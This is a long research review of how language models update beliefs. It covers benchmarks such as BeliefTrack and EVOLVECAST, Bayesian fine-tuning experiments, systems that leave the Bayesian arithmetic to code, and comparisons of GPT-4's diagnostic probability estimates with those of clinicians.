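*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that covers longer conversations and uses a program to compute the correct belief after every message. In one task, the model sees sets of three numbers labelled yes or no and must list every candidate rule that fits all the labels. For example, the candidates might be that the numbers ascend, that their sum is over 10, and that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

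| Message | Rules that fit so far |
|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6: yes | All three |
| 3, 8, 1: no | Ascending; difference at most 5 |
| 1, 2, 9: yes | Ascending |
| 2, 4, 7: yes | Ascending |
| Correction: 3, 8, 1 should be yes | Sum over 10 |

The fourth message adds nothing, so a wrong list after it is a "failed stay". The correction brings back a rule that the evidence had seemed to exclude, and a wrong list after it is a "failed update". A "failed isolation" occurs when a model gives the right list on the evidence alone but a wrong one after the researchers add irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority or emotional pressure. The other task uses instrument readings to find faults in an electrical circuit.

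Xu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. Qwen2.5 7B, an older model, had failure rates of at least 97% on every measure. On the number task, the newer Qwen3.5 9B had failure rates of 47% for stays, 60% for updates and 84% for isolations. If runs fail independently, a 47% failure rate means that about 19% of individual runs failed.

A model can fail a stay by abandoning the right list or by never having found it, because the definition requires only a wrong list after the evidence has stopped changing the answer. Cases of the second kind probably account for many of the older model's failures. They are less of a problem for failed isolations, where the model must first succeed without the irrelevant text.

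Errors became more common as more messages separated a mistaken label from its correction. A prompt that explained how to track the evidence made Qwen3.5 9B slightly worse at updating on both tasks. But training the model to produce the correct lists on the number task reduced failed updates from 60% to 8% on that task and from 63% to 21% on the circuit task. In a smaller trial with irrelevant text, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates between 20% and 47%, so larger models have this problem too.

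How the researchers asked the question also mattered here. When they asked a model to rank the rules, it sometimes put a correct rule first even though it had left that rule off its list.

A model's answers can also change without any relevant evidence. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, told models to choose one of ten numbers secretly and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they asked in a separate copy of the conversation which number the model had chosen. On 43% of turns, GPT-4o named a different number than it had the previous time. This is weaker evidence about belief updating, because the model had no written record of its choice. The drift went away when the conversation included the chosen number.

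*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found large shifts in GPT-5's stated beliefs after debate and persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more susceptible to gradual change while reading and doing research. What the models read may have justified some of those changes. BeliefTrack avoids this ambiguity by computing the right answer, but it covers only artificial problems.

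### Forecasts before and after the news

Nobody can compute the correct posterior for a forecast of a real event, so Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used human forecasts instead. Their test, EVOLVECAST, has 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The questions come from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and each had at least 100 forecasts. The researchers took a new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, then searched for a matching news story from the preceding week.

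The researchers tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a non-reasoning counterpart of each. Each model made one forecast as of the question's opening date and another as of the news date, with the headline in the prompt. The forecast was either a score from 1 to 10 or the token probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answer.

The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's in 21% to 35% of cases, while choosing at random between up, down and no change would agree a third of the time. With stated scores, the typical gap between a model's change and the crowd's was 15 to 16 percentage points, based on the square root of the reported squared errors. When asked only for the direction, the two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd 47% and 49% of the time.

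Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' shifts were "heavily underresponsive", but the size of any under-response is unknown. Squared error is the same whether a model moves 15 points too far or 15 points too little. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, also notes that the main text contains no direct comparison of how far models and humans moved. The best evidence of under-response is that the larger reasoning models leaned towards "no change" when asked only for a direction.

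Several features of the comparison could create or hide an under-response:

- The crowd's change covers everything that happened since the question opened, but the model sees a single headline. Supplying all the collected headlines didn't help, though. Agreement fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for the largest.
- A crowd forecast that rises from 41% to 42% counts as a move up. A model using a ten-point scale can't make so small a change, so if it sensibly stays put, it counts as wrong.
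- The researchers rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%. They describe no such rescaling for the models. This shrinks the crowd's movements near the top of the range and could make a model appear to over-update.

### Are human forecasters a sound standard?

Using the crowd instead of the final outcome makes sense because a forecast can be right when it is made, whatever happens later. If an event has a 30% chance after some news, a forecast of 30% is right at that time even if the event then happens. Yuan and colleagues also argue that Metaculus forecasts have a strong record, but they report that only about half of the observed frequencies fell within the 90% interval around perfect calibration, compared with the roughly 90% expected for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

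Even perfect calibration would not establish that the crowd updates correctly, since the reasoner in the first section who ignored the medical test was perfectly calibrated. In experiments, people revise their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. A crowd average can also lag behind the news because some forecasters have not yet returned to the question.

Suppose a story should raise a probability from 40% to 60%, but the crowd moves to 50% that day and reaches 60% a week later. A model that goes straight to 60% has updated correctly, but if EVOLVECAST used the crowd's forecast from that day, it would record the model as 10 points too high. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) describes a way to detect such delays in prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events. For sports, a statistical model of past games gives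 a benchmark probability for each state of play. If the gap between this benchmark and the market price predicts later price changes, the market was slow to react. Most political questions have no such benchmark, but researchers can still check whether the crowd's latest move predicts its next one. Until they do, agreement with the crowd shows how closely a model matches human forecasters, and is only indirect evidence that it updated correctly.

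### How current models revise

Jhang's study from October 2026 includes much newer models and controls the content of the evidence. A model reads a short description of a scene and states the probability of a claim about it. In a separate chat, the model answers again after reading the same description plus one extra sentence, which human annotators wrote to make the claim more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but a nearby water festival makes rain less likely. The extra sentence begins with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The table gives the average change in the stated probability, in percentage points.

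| Model | Supporting, learned | Opposing, learned | Supporting, hearsay | Opposing, hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | −24.7 | +23.3 | −16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | −18.6 | +24.0 | −13.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high reasoning) | +27.9 | −28.7 | +24.9 | −23.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +14.4 | −25.6 | +4.7 | −25.7 |

GPT-6.1 Sol moved in the expected direction for 83% of the sentences and in the opposite direction for 9%. For OLMo 2, from 2024, the figures were 55% and 16%. Jhang checked a sample of 20 labels and agreed with only 17, so some apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

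A smaller response to hearsay makes sense, because a report may be false. But hearsay also made GPT-6.1 Sol move in the wrong direction more often, 12% of the time instead of 9%, and simply discounting an unreliable report would not have that effect.

The form of the question affected OLMo 2, the weaker model, much more than GPT-6.1 Sol. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, OLMo 2's average movement in the expected direction fell from 20.0 to 6.3 points, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell only from 25.3 to 22.8. A researcher could conclude that OLMo 2 responds strongly or weakly to the same sentences, depending on how they ask. Jhang does not claim that any of these movements is the right size, because the annotators supplied only the expected directions.

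Other studies find that models update too much. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B used written reasoning to answer 500 forecasting questions, 15% of which resolved as yes. Adding news articles raised its average forecast from 33% to 49% and worsened its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts ranked the questions, rose slightly from 0.71 to 0.72. The model therefore got some useful information from the news but became far too confident that events would happen. The reasoning models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* also over-reacted to new results, so EVOLVECAST's conclusion that models under-respond doesn't hold for models in general.

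Forecasting agents, which search for evidence over many steps, can make large and sensible revisions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked two trained agents across 408 questions and found that their Brier scores generally improved between the first and last recorded forecasts. One question asked whether a price would reach $188 in a certain week. An agent found a daily high of $189.33 and put the probability at 98%. It then learned that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast to 58% and eventually 45%. Park and colleagues also withdrew support in their tests, but here the agent had to find out for itself that the evidence didn't count.

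Some developers use only part of the model's revision in the final forecast. In an example from *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), a model that knows the market's probability reads additional text and answers 80%. The system gives the market a weight of 70% and the model 30%, for a final forecast of 55.5%. These figures imply a market probability of 45%, so the system keeps 10.5 points of the model's 35-point revision.

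*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an agent that revises a probability and a summary of the evidence at each step. Its forecasts were less accurate when it applied Bayes' rule to likelihoods estimated by the model instead of revising the probability directly. As in the earlier coherence experiments, the likelihood estimates may have been poor, so this result does not show that the direct revisions were Bayesian.

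### The size of an update

Tests that state beliefs in words reveal errors that a problem with one prior and one test result can't. For example, a model may treat the withdrawal of a reason for a claim as evidence that the claim is false, or fail to reconsider a possibility after the information that ruled it out is corrected. Tests that use news also require the model to judge how relevant and reliable the evidence is, which it doesn't have to do when given a likelihood ratio.

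But a model can reach the correct conclusion with a very wrong probability. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) notes that AGM-like theories cover only full belief, while Bayesian theories cover degrees of belief. For the patient whose symptoms give a 20% chance of disease, a positive test should raise the probability to 69%. A model that raises it to 51% and one that raises it to 99% both correctly switch from "probably healthy" to "probably ill". For the person picked at random, a model that ignores the positive test still correctly answers "probably healthy".

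A correct Bayesian can fail an AGM test. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty, with probabilities of 40% for Ann, 35% for Bob and 25% for Carl, and a detective believes any claim with a probability above 50%. The detective then believes that Ann is innocent, at 60%. Evidence that clears Carl contradicts none of the detective's beliefs, but it raises Ann's probability of guilt to 40/75, or 53%. The detective must stop believing that Ann is innocent, which violates preservation. This matters less when a benchmark uses strict logical deduction than when it uses everyday conclusions that are only probable.

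How much a belief should change also depends on how much evidence already supports it. Two reasoners may both give a coin a 70% chance of heads, one based on the equivalent of 10 flips and the other on 1,000. After ten tails in a row, Bayes' rule lowers the first estimate to 35% and the second only to 69%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that, in smaller models, being told a rate changed only the stated estimate, while seeing a record of outcomes changed only how the model continued and revised. This difference was smaller in larger models such as Qwen3 32B.

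## Experiments that train models to update, or do the calculation outside them

Researchers have tried to improve models' updates by training them on examples of good updating, giving them better instructions, and asking them only for the inputs to Bayes' rule while ordinary code does the calculation. These methods are most useful if they also work on new tasks, new prompts, and evidence without specified likelihoods.

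### A Bayesian assistant as teacher

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), models act as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. A simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer. The model has to infer the user's tastes, which stay fixed, from these choices. The user has one of five attitudes to each feature, from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. That makes 625 possible combinations, or 624 without the user who is indifferent to everything.

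The problem is small enough for a program, the Bayesian assistant, to solve exactly. The program starts by giving all 624 users the same probability. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. This is Bayes' rule with likelihoods of 0 and 1. The program then recommends the flight that best suits the average preferences of the remaining users.

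After each round, the researchers tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The Bayesian assistant's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Most untrained models improved little after the first round. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B improved more, from 45% to 58%. People doing the same task went from 39% to 47%. All of these models are now old, and none had a reasoning mode. Neither asking Gemma 2 9B to think step by step nor giving it 30 rounds instead of five made much difference.

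Failures of updating explain only part of these low scores, because Gemma also had trouble turning preferences into a choice. When Qiu and colleagues gave it the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, it still chose the right flight only 38% of the time.

The researchers then trained three small models on 6,240 five-round conversations. One version of each model learned to imitate the Bayesian assistant, which often guessed wrong in early rounds. Another learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. Qiu and colleagues expected the models to learn more about updating from the Bayesian assistant's uncertain guesses, because the oracle's answers depended on information the models didn't have.

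In theory, training on the correct answers should eventually teach a model the same choices as training on the Bayesian assistant's answers. Suppose that 60% of the users who fit the evidence so far would choose flight 1 next. The oracle names flight 1 in 60% of these cases and another flight in the rest, so a model that minimises log loss would learn to give flight 1 a probability of 60% and recommend it. The Bayesian assistant would normally recommend flight 1 every time, so its answers teach that choice with much less noise. But they could also teach the model to be nearly certain of flight 1, when the right probability is 60%.

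The table shows the accuracy of each version. The models had no training on hotels or web shopping.

| Model | Training | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels, round 5 | Web shopping, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| | Correct answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| | Bayesian assistant | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 36% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
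| | Correct answers | 48% | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| | Bayesian assistant | 57% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37% | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| | Correct answers | 43% | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| | Bayesian assistant | 55% | 68% | 59% | 69% |

Seeing mistakes was not enough to produce the benefit. When the researchers replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45% on flights. The benefit also didn't depend entirely on the teacher having the right prior. Gemma still reached 66% when its teacher started with a prior that was wrong and opposite to Gemma's own.

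### How far the training transfers

Web shopping is the most interesting test because it uses descriptions of real products, and nobody has specified the likelihood of each choice. Training on flights raised accuracy by 11 to 26 percentage points, though training directly on shopping did better, reaching 81% to 84% accuracy. For Qwen, training on the correct answers alone produced most of the gain. The task still requires inferring one user's tastes from five choices, so the result doesn't show that the training would help a model interpret a blood test.

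The gains from Bayesian teaching did not always carry over to a different kind of question. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then used code to choose flights based on the ratings. Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of these choices from 48% to 72% for Gemma and from 47% to 72% for Llama. For Qwen, accuracy rose only from 34% to 36%, even though the accuracy of its own recommendations had risen from 37% to 68%. A model can therefore learn to act on evidence without getting better at reporting what it has inferred.

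With 500 human users, the trained models did better than the Bayesian assistant that had taught them. People's choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, and the assistant permanently rules out a user's true preferences after one inconsistent choice. It does this because its likelihoods assume users never make mistakes, not because of a flaw in Bayes' rule. The untrained models also did well with people from the start, without learning anything about them, because most people want cheap flights.

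### As Bayesian as their beliefs allow

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of the same trained models to find out why they still fall short of their teacher. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* uses "Bayesian fine-tuning" to mean the training already described, in which the model learns by ordinary next-token prediction of the assistant's recommendations and never sees the assistant's probabilities.

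In the main tests, which used Gemma 2 9B, the Bayesian-trained model's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian assistant's 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, as Bayes' rule requires.

The researchers then trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate the model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations. They put these estimates into the Bayesian assistant's rule for choosing a flight. For the Bayesian-trained model, this raised agreement with the assistant only from 84% to 86%. The model was already choosing almost as well as its decoded beliefs allowed, so the remaining disagreement seemed to come from the beliefs themselves. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which suggests that its activations contained useful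 information about the user that it did not fully use in its choices.

Changing the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs also changed its recommendations. When Tsvilodub and colleagues inserted activations typical of a particular preference, the model changed or kept its recommendation as the assistant would in 77% of cases, weighting cases that called for a change and cases that did not equally. The other model did so in 52% of cases, close to chance.

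The conclusion about where the gap lies is less certain than the title suggests. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that the probes give only a noisy estimate of the beliefs. They also found no significant relationship between errors in the decoded beliefs and errors in the model's choice probabilities across individual cases. Both trained models put more probability on their preferred flight than the assistant's beliefs justified, as one would expect from training on recommendations alone.

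### Training on whole distributions

One remedy for that overconfidence is to train the model on probabilities. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model write thousands of short scenarios about sport, healthcare and other subjects. It then turned each scenario into a probabilistic program, which is code that specifies how hidden quantities, such as a player's strength, produce the observed results. Running the program gives a posterior distribution over answers from 0 to 100. The training loss is

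loss = −(sum over answers of posterior probability × ln of the model's probability)

which is lowest when the model's distribution matches the program's.

Training Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B in this way, without written reasoning, substantially reduced their errors on new scenarios, including ones with patterns of evidence absent from the training data. A model trained only on sports scenarios also improved on healthcare ones. But the reference posteriors are only as accurate as the programs that produced them, which a language model also wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were further from the reference than untrained Llama's, possibly because it made different assumptions where a story was ambiguous. Human judgments of the sports scenarios provide some independent support. The trained Llama's answers accounted for 78% of the variance in people's average answers, up from 51% before training.

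On the flight task, Llama became better calibrated but barely better at learning from evidence. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.467 to 0.218, while its accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have fallen from about 85% to 61%. Its log loss fell from 2.91 to 1.25, still worse than the 1.10 it would have scored by giving each of the three flights a probability of one third. Models learned much more about this task by imitating the Bayesian assistant, though they were also trained on it.

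Training on the full distribution still worked better than training on its average. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the average, calibration error on the flight task fell only to 0.380 and accuracy dropped slightly.

### Instructions without training

If a model already knows Bayes' rule, a good prompt might be enough. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, using trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They had a model play the court, gave it the evidence in three parts, and asked it after each part whether to convict. They prompted it to follow Bayes' rule or a particular distortion of it, such as the formula from the first section with unequal weights on the prior and the evidence. They did not tell it how strong any piece of evidence was.

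Large models often changed their verdicts in the direction the instructions intended. When told to give the evidence too much weight, DeepSeek V3.1 convicted in 88% of cases after seeing the most incriminating evidence first, up from 56% under Bayesian instructions. Not every large model did so. A rule that pulls beliefs towards a fixed reference cut GPT-5's convictions from 87% to 26%, but GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 94% to 98%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not follow the rules consistently.

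Cheng and colleagues also report that the order of the evidence still affected the verdicts of every model told to update as a Bayesian. Only the final round can show this, because by then the models have seen the same evidence in either order. In the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when the incriminating evidence came first and in 22% when it came last. But at that point it had seen different evidence under the two orders, so a perfect Bayesian would also have responded differently.

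Reinforcement learning helped small models more. The model earned more reward the closer its stated probability was to the target. On rules with more extreme settings than those in training, average error fell from 24 to 18 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27 to 17 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The targets relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the strength of the evidence, so part of the gain may come from learning to rate evidence as Gemini does.

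### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Researchers can also do the updating in code instead of improving the model's own updates. The model proposes hypotheses and estimates how likely the evidence would be under each, and the code calculates the updated probabilities. *MedClarify*, by Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to diagnosis. A language model lists five candidate diseases and writes possible follow-up questions. The system asks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, then uses Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities after the answer.

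One of its test cases is a 50-year-old man with severe pain in the lower chest, who turns out to have acute pancreatitis. Suppose there are three candidates, and the man answers "yes" when asked whether the pain spreads to his back. With invented numbers, the update would be:

| Diagnosis | Prior | Likelihood of "yes" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 60% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 27% |
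| Acute pancreatitis | 30% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 68% |
| Muscle strain | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.22, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. If the model had wrongly put the likelihood of "yes" at 0.40 for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, the code would have given that diagnosis 60% and pancreatitis 37.5%. It would have ranked the wrong disease first even though its arithmetic was correct.

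A different error occurs when findings depend on each other. If the next question is whether the man feels pain between his shoulder blades, another "yes" may add little to the first answer. Code that reuses the same likelihoods wrongly raises the probability of pancreatitis from 68% to 91%. To avoid this, the model has to estimate how likely the new answer is given both the disease and the earlier answers. Those likelihoods would be close to 1 for all three diagnoses, so the posterior would stay near 68%.

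MedClarify may be vulnerable to this kind of double counting. Wong and colleagues state Bayes' rule but don't specify how the system obtains the likelihoods. At each turn, the model produces new confidence scores from the whole case, including all earlier answers. If the code treats these scores as likelihoods, it counts the earlier answers again. If two diagnoses start at even odds and two independent answers each favour the same one by a factor of 3, the correct odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. But the scores would be 3 to 1 after the first answer and 9 to 1 after the second, and multiplying them would give 27 to 1, or 96%. A third answer with no information would leave the scores at 9 to 1 but raise the result to 99.6%. The system slightly smooths its probabilities after each update, but this would lower the figure only to 99.0%, still above the 97% at which it stops asking questions.

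MedClarify also starts with equal probabilities for all its candidate diagnoses, which is a form of base-rate neglect. Wong and colleagues compared it with a simpler system that also asked questions. They used 469 published cases, hid everything except the patient's demographics and main symptom, and had a language model play the patient. MedClarify performed better. With Llama 3.3 70B, its top diagnosis was correct in 36% to 48% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 28% to 44% for the simpler system. Expected calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.16. With GPT-5.1, accuracy on one dataset improved only from 48.1% to 50.4%. The two systems differed in how they chose questions as well as in how they updated, so it's unclear from this comparison how much Bayes' rule contributed.

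### Filtering hypotheses

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) avoids a full Bayesian update because it would need too many calls to the model. In 20 Questions, its system has a language model propose hypotheses about the answer, then check each one against every reply so far. The system discards any hypothesis under which a reply would have been too improbable and gives the rest equal weight.

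This filter loses information. If a bear makes each of five replies 90% likely and an otter makes each 60% likely, Bayes' rule gives the bear 88% and the otter 12%, assuming equal priors and independent replies. The filter would leave them at 50% each if 60% is above the threshold. But a repeated finding does no harm, because removing an animal twice is the same as removing it once. A mistaken likelihood can do more damage than under Bayes' rule, since one wrong judgment about the bear can eliminate it.

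The system also uses the likelihoods to choose questions. A question is useful if its answer is uncertain now but would be clear once the hypothesis was known. When the target is a famous person, "Is this person European?" usually meets both conditions. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal fails the second, because the answer would be a guess even if the person's identity were known.

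With GPT-4o, BED-LLM identified 93% of animals, compared with 45% when the model asked its own questions. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the filter and took GPT-4o's beliefs directly from the conversation, success fell to 25%, so external calculation with poor beliefs was worse than none. All the models in this study date from 2024, and Filbry and colleagues later found that newer open models in reasoning mode could match BED-LLM with a plain prompt.

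External calculation is easy to apply to new subjects, because the formula never changes and the model can supply a likelihood for almost anything. Choudhury and colleagues also used their system to recommend films after five questions about a person's tastes. It did better than simple prompting, even when a different model played the person. This shows only that the likelihoods were good enough to choose useful questions and films. The forecasting agent described earlier made less accurate predictions when code applied Bayes' rule to the model's likelihoods. For medical use, researchers could check the likelihoods directly by comparing a model's estimates of how often patients with a disease have a given symptom against patient records.

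## Clinical vignettes and patient records

Doctors have to revise probabilities whenever a test result comes back, but most do it poorly when researchers ask for numbers. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 22 studies in which health professionals or students had to combine a pre-test probability with a test's accuracy. In the 13 studies that reported how many participants worked out the post-test probability correctly, the share ranged from 0% to 61%.

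Most participants overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result. In one study, 56% raised their estimate after a negative result, when they should have lowered it. In five studies, participants did better when the question used counts of people, as in the first section's example, instead of percentages. A language model could therefore be more accurate than a typical doctor and still deviate far from Bayes' rule.

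### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4, now an old model, with clinicians on five cases from an earlier survey of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each case had reference probabilities for the disease before testing and after a positive or negative result. The researchers gave GPT-4 each case 100 times, with a simple prompt that made it give a number.

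In the table, average error is the mean distance from the reference answer, in percentage points. The last case was a statistics problem, which GPT-4 solved by formal calculation.

| Case | Reference | GPT-4, median | Clinicians, median | GPT-4, average error | Clinicians, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before test | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 39.5 | 47.3 |
| After positive | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 38.5 | 38.4 |
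| After negative | 10–19% | 25% | 50% | 10.7 | 39.5 |
| Breast cancer, before test | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| After positive | 3–9% | 8% | 50% | 4.4 | 47.5 |
| After negative | under 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| Cardiac ischemia, before test | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 1.3 | 11.8 |
| After positive | 2–11% | 69% | 70% | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| After negative | 0.4–3% | 5% | 5% | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| Urinary infection, before test | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 26.2 | 32.2 |
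| After positive | 0–8% | 90% | 80% | 87.8 | 62.2 |
| After negative | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| Statistics problem, after positive | 2% | 2% | 95% | 0.04 | 74.4 |
| After negative | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0 | 22.9 |

In every case, GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians both before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, it did better in two cases, about the same in two and worse in one. The question for that last case labeled the problem a urinary tract infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without an infection. Some clinicians noticed this, while GPT-4 probably accepted the label.

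Part of GPT-4's advantage came from giving similar answers each time. In the urinary case, the median clinician's estimate before testing was closer to the reference than GPT-4's, but the clinicians' answers varied so much that their average error was larger. Consistency helps only when the usual answer is accurate. After the positive test for cardiac ischemia (reduced blood flow to the heart), most doctors who consulted GPT-4 would have seen a figure close to 69%, although the reference was 2% to 11%.

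The medians also show roughly where GPT-4 went wrong, because dividing the post-test odds by the pre-test odds gives the likelihood ratio the model effectively used. For cardiac ischemia, its pre-test estimate of 3% was within the reference range. Moving from 3% to 69% takes a likelihood ratio of about 72, but the highest ratio consistent with the reference ranges is 12, so nearly all of the error came from over-updating.

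For pneumonia, GPT-4's prior of 72% was the larger problem. Even updating by a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which the middle of the reference ranges implies, would have raised it to 86%, well above the correct 46% to 65%. For breast cancer, GPT-4's prior was at least three times too high, but it then updated by a ratio of no more than 9, when the reference ranges require at least 10. These errors offset each other, so its answer of 8% after a positive test was within the correct range.

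A later model improved more at naming diseases than at estimating their probabilities. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, on the same five cases. Its probability estimates were only modestly better than GPT-4's overall, although they were much closer to the reference after the tests for cardiac ischemia. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one or a very close one in 89% of 70 difficult published cases, compared with 73% for GPT-4.

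The statistics problem that GPT-4 solved called for a standard calculation. Weisenthal (2024), in *ChatGPT and post-test probability*, found that GPT-4's predecessor, ChatGPT 3.5, had trouble when a medical problem differed slightly from the textbook version. In 2023, Weisenthal asked it 20 times to write out Bayes' rule for the probability of A given B and C, and it gave a valid formula every time. Weisenthal then replaced the letters with Covid, a positive test and a cough. In half of the answers, ChatGPT used the same test sensitivity for all patients, whether or not they had a cough. Symptoms can affect sensitivity, however, and one rapid test detected a larger share of infections in people with symptoms than in people without them.

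When the prompt also used the words "sensitivity" and "specificity", ChatGPT made this mistake in 80% of its answers. The math problem was essentially the same throughout, so the medical vocabulary probably led the model to use the formula from medical textbooks, which usually has no term for symptoms.

### Pre-test probabilities from patient records

Researchers can compare a model's estimates for real patients with the diagnoses that doctors eventually made, even without a reference range. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, did this with the records of 660 hospital patients. They converted vital signs and laboratory results into text and asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, both now old, whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure. They obtained probabilities both by reading the token probabilities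 of "yes" and "no" options and by asking for a percentage.

Neither method distinguished patients who had a disease from those who didn't. The average AUROC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated percentages, and guessing would give 0.5. The token probabilities for all patients were between 32.3% and 33.7%. This narrow range may partly reflect how the researchers normalised the scores, but compressing scores would not by itself change their ranking, and AUROC depends only on ranking.

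With answers this uniform, calibration depends almost entirely on how common the disease is. Llama's token probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.07 for sepsis (43% of patients), 0.21 for arrhythmia (16%) and 0.25 for heart failure (11%). Answering 33% for everyone would give similar errors of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22. The low error for sepsis is therefore a coincidence, not evidence that the model had assessed the patients.

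When Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on the models' internal activations, it predicted sepsis almost as well as a classifier trained directly on the records. The activations therefore contained usable information from the measurements that neither way of asking the models for a probability recovered.

A good pre-test probability also depends on where the patient is. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, adjusts its diagnoses for this. The researchers gave it 322 cases from a radiology journal's quiz and asked for a diagnosis and two alternatives for each. The correct answer was among the three in 64.9% of cases when the prompt gave no setting. That share rose to 70.2% when they told the model that the cases came from a quiz, where rare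 diseases are more likely, and fell to 59.9% when they told it that the patient was at a primary care clinic.

The fall in accuracy is a good sign, because a Bayesian who believed the false description would also have shifted towards common diseases, which are more likely in primary care, and missed more of the quiz answers. But the experiment measured only which diagnoses the model listed, so we can't tell whether its priors changed by the right amount. The quiz prompt also stated that rare diseases were more likely, so the model didn't have to work this out.

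Accuracy on diagnosis questions is weak evidence about belief updating in general, because much simpler methods can achieve similar accuracy. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that counts how often each diagnosis appears near each symptom in a large collection of text, then combines the counts using Bayes' rule as if the symptoms were independent. On 719 exam questions with five options, the program chose the correct diagnosis 46.7% of the time. OLMo 7B, a language model trained on the same text, scored 44.1%. The older LLaMA 65B scored 47.0%, compared with 44.5% for the counting program when it used a reconstruction of LLaMA's training text.

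But the language models weren't simply counting words. OLMo and the program were both right on 24.8% of questions, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated.

### Scoring reactions against a panel of experts

The script concordance test, used in medical schools, measures how a judgment changes rather than the final diagnosis. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, then adds a new finding. For example, a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung and learns that the patient had surgery two weeks ago. The test taker rates the finding's effect on the diagnosis from −2 to +2, where 0 means no effect.

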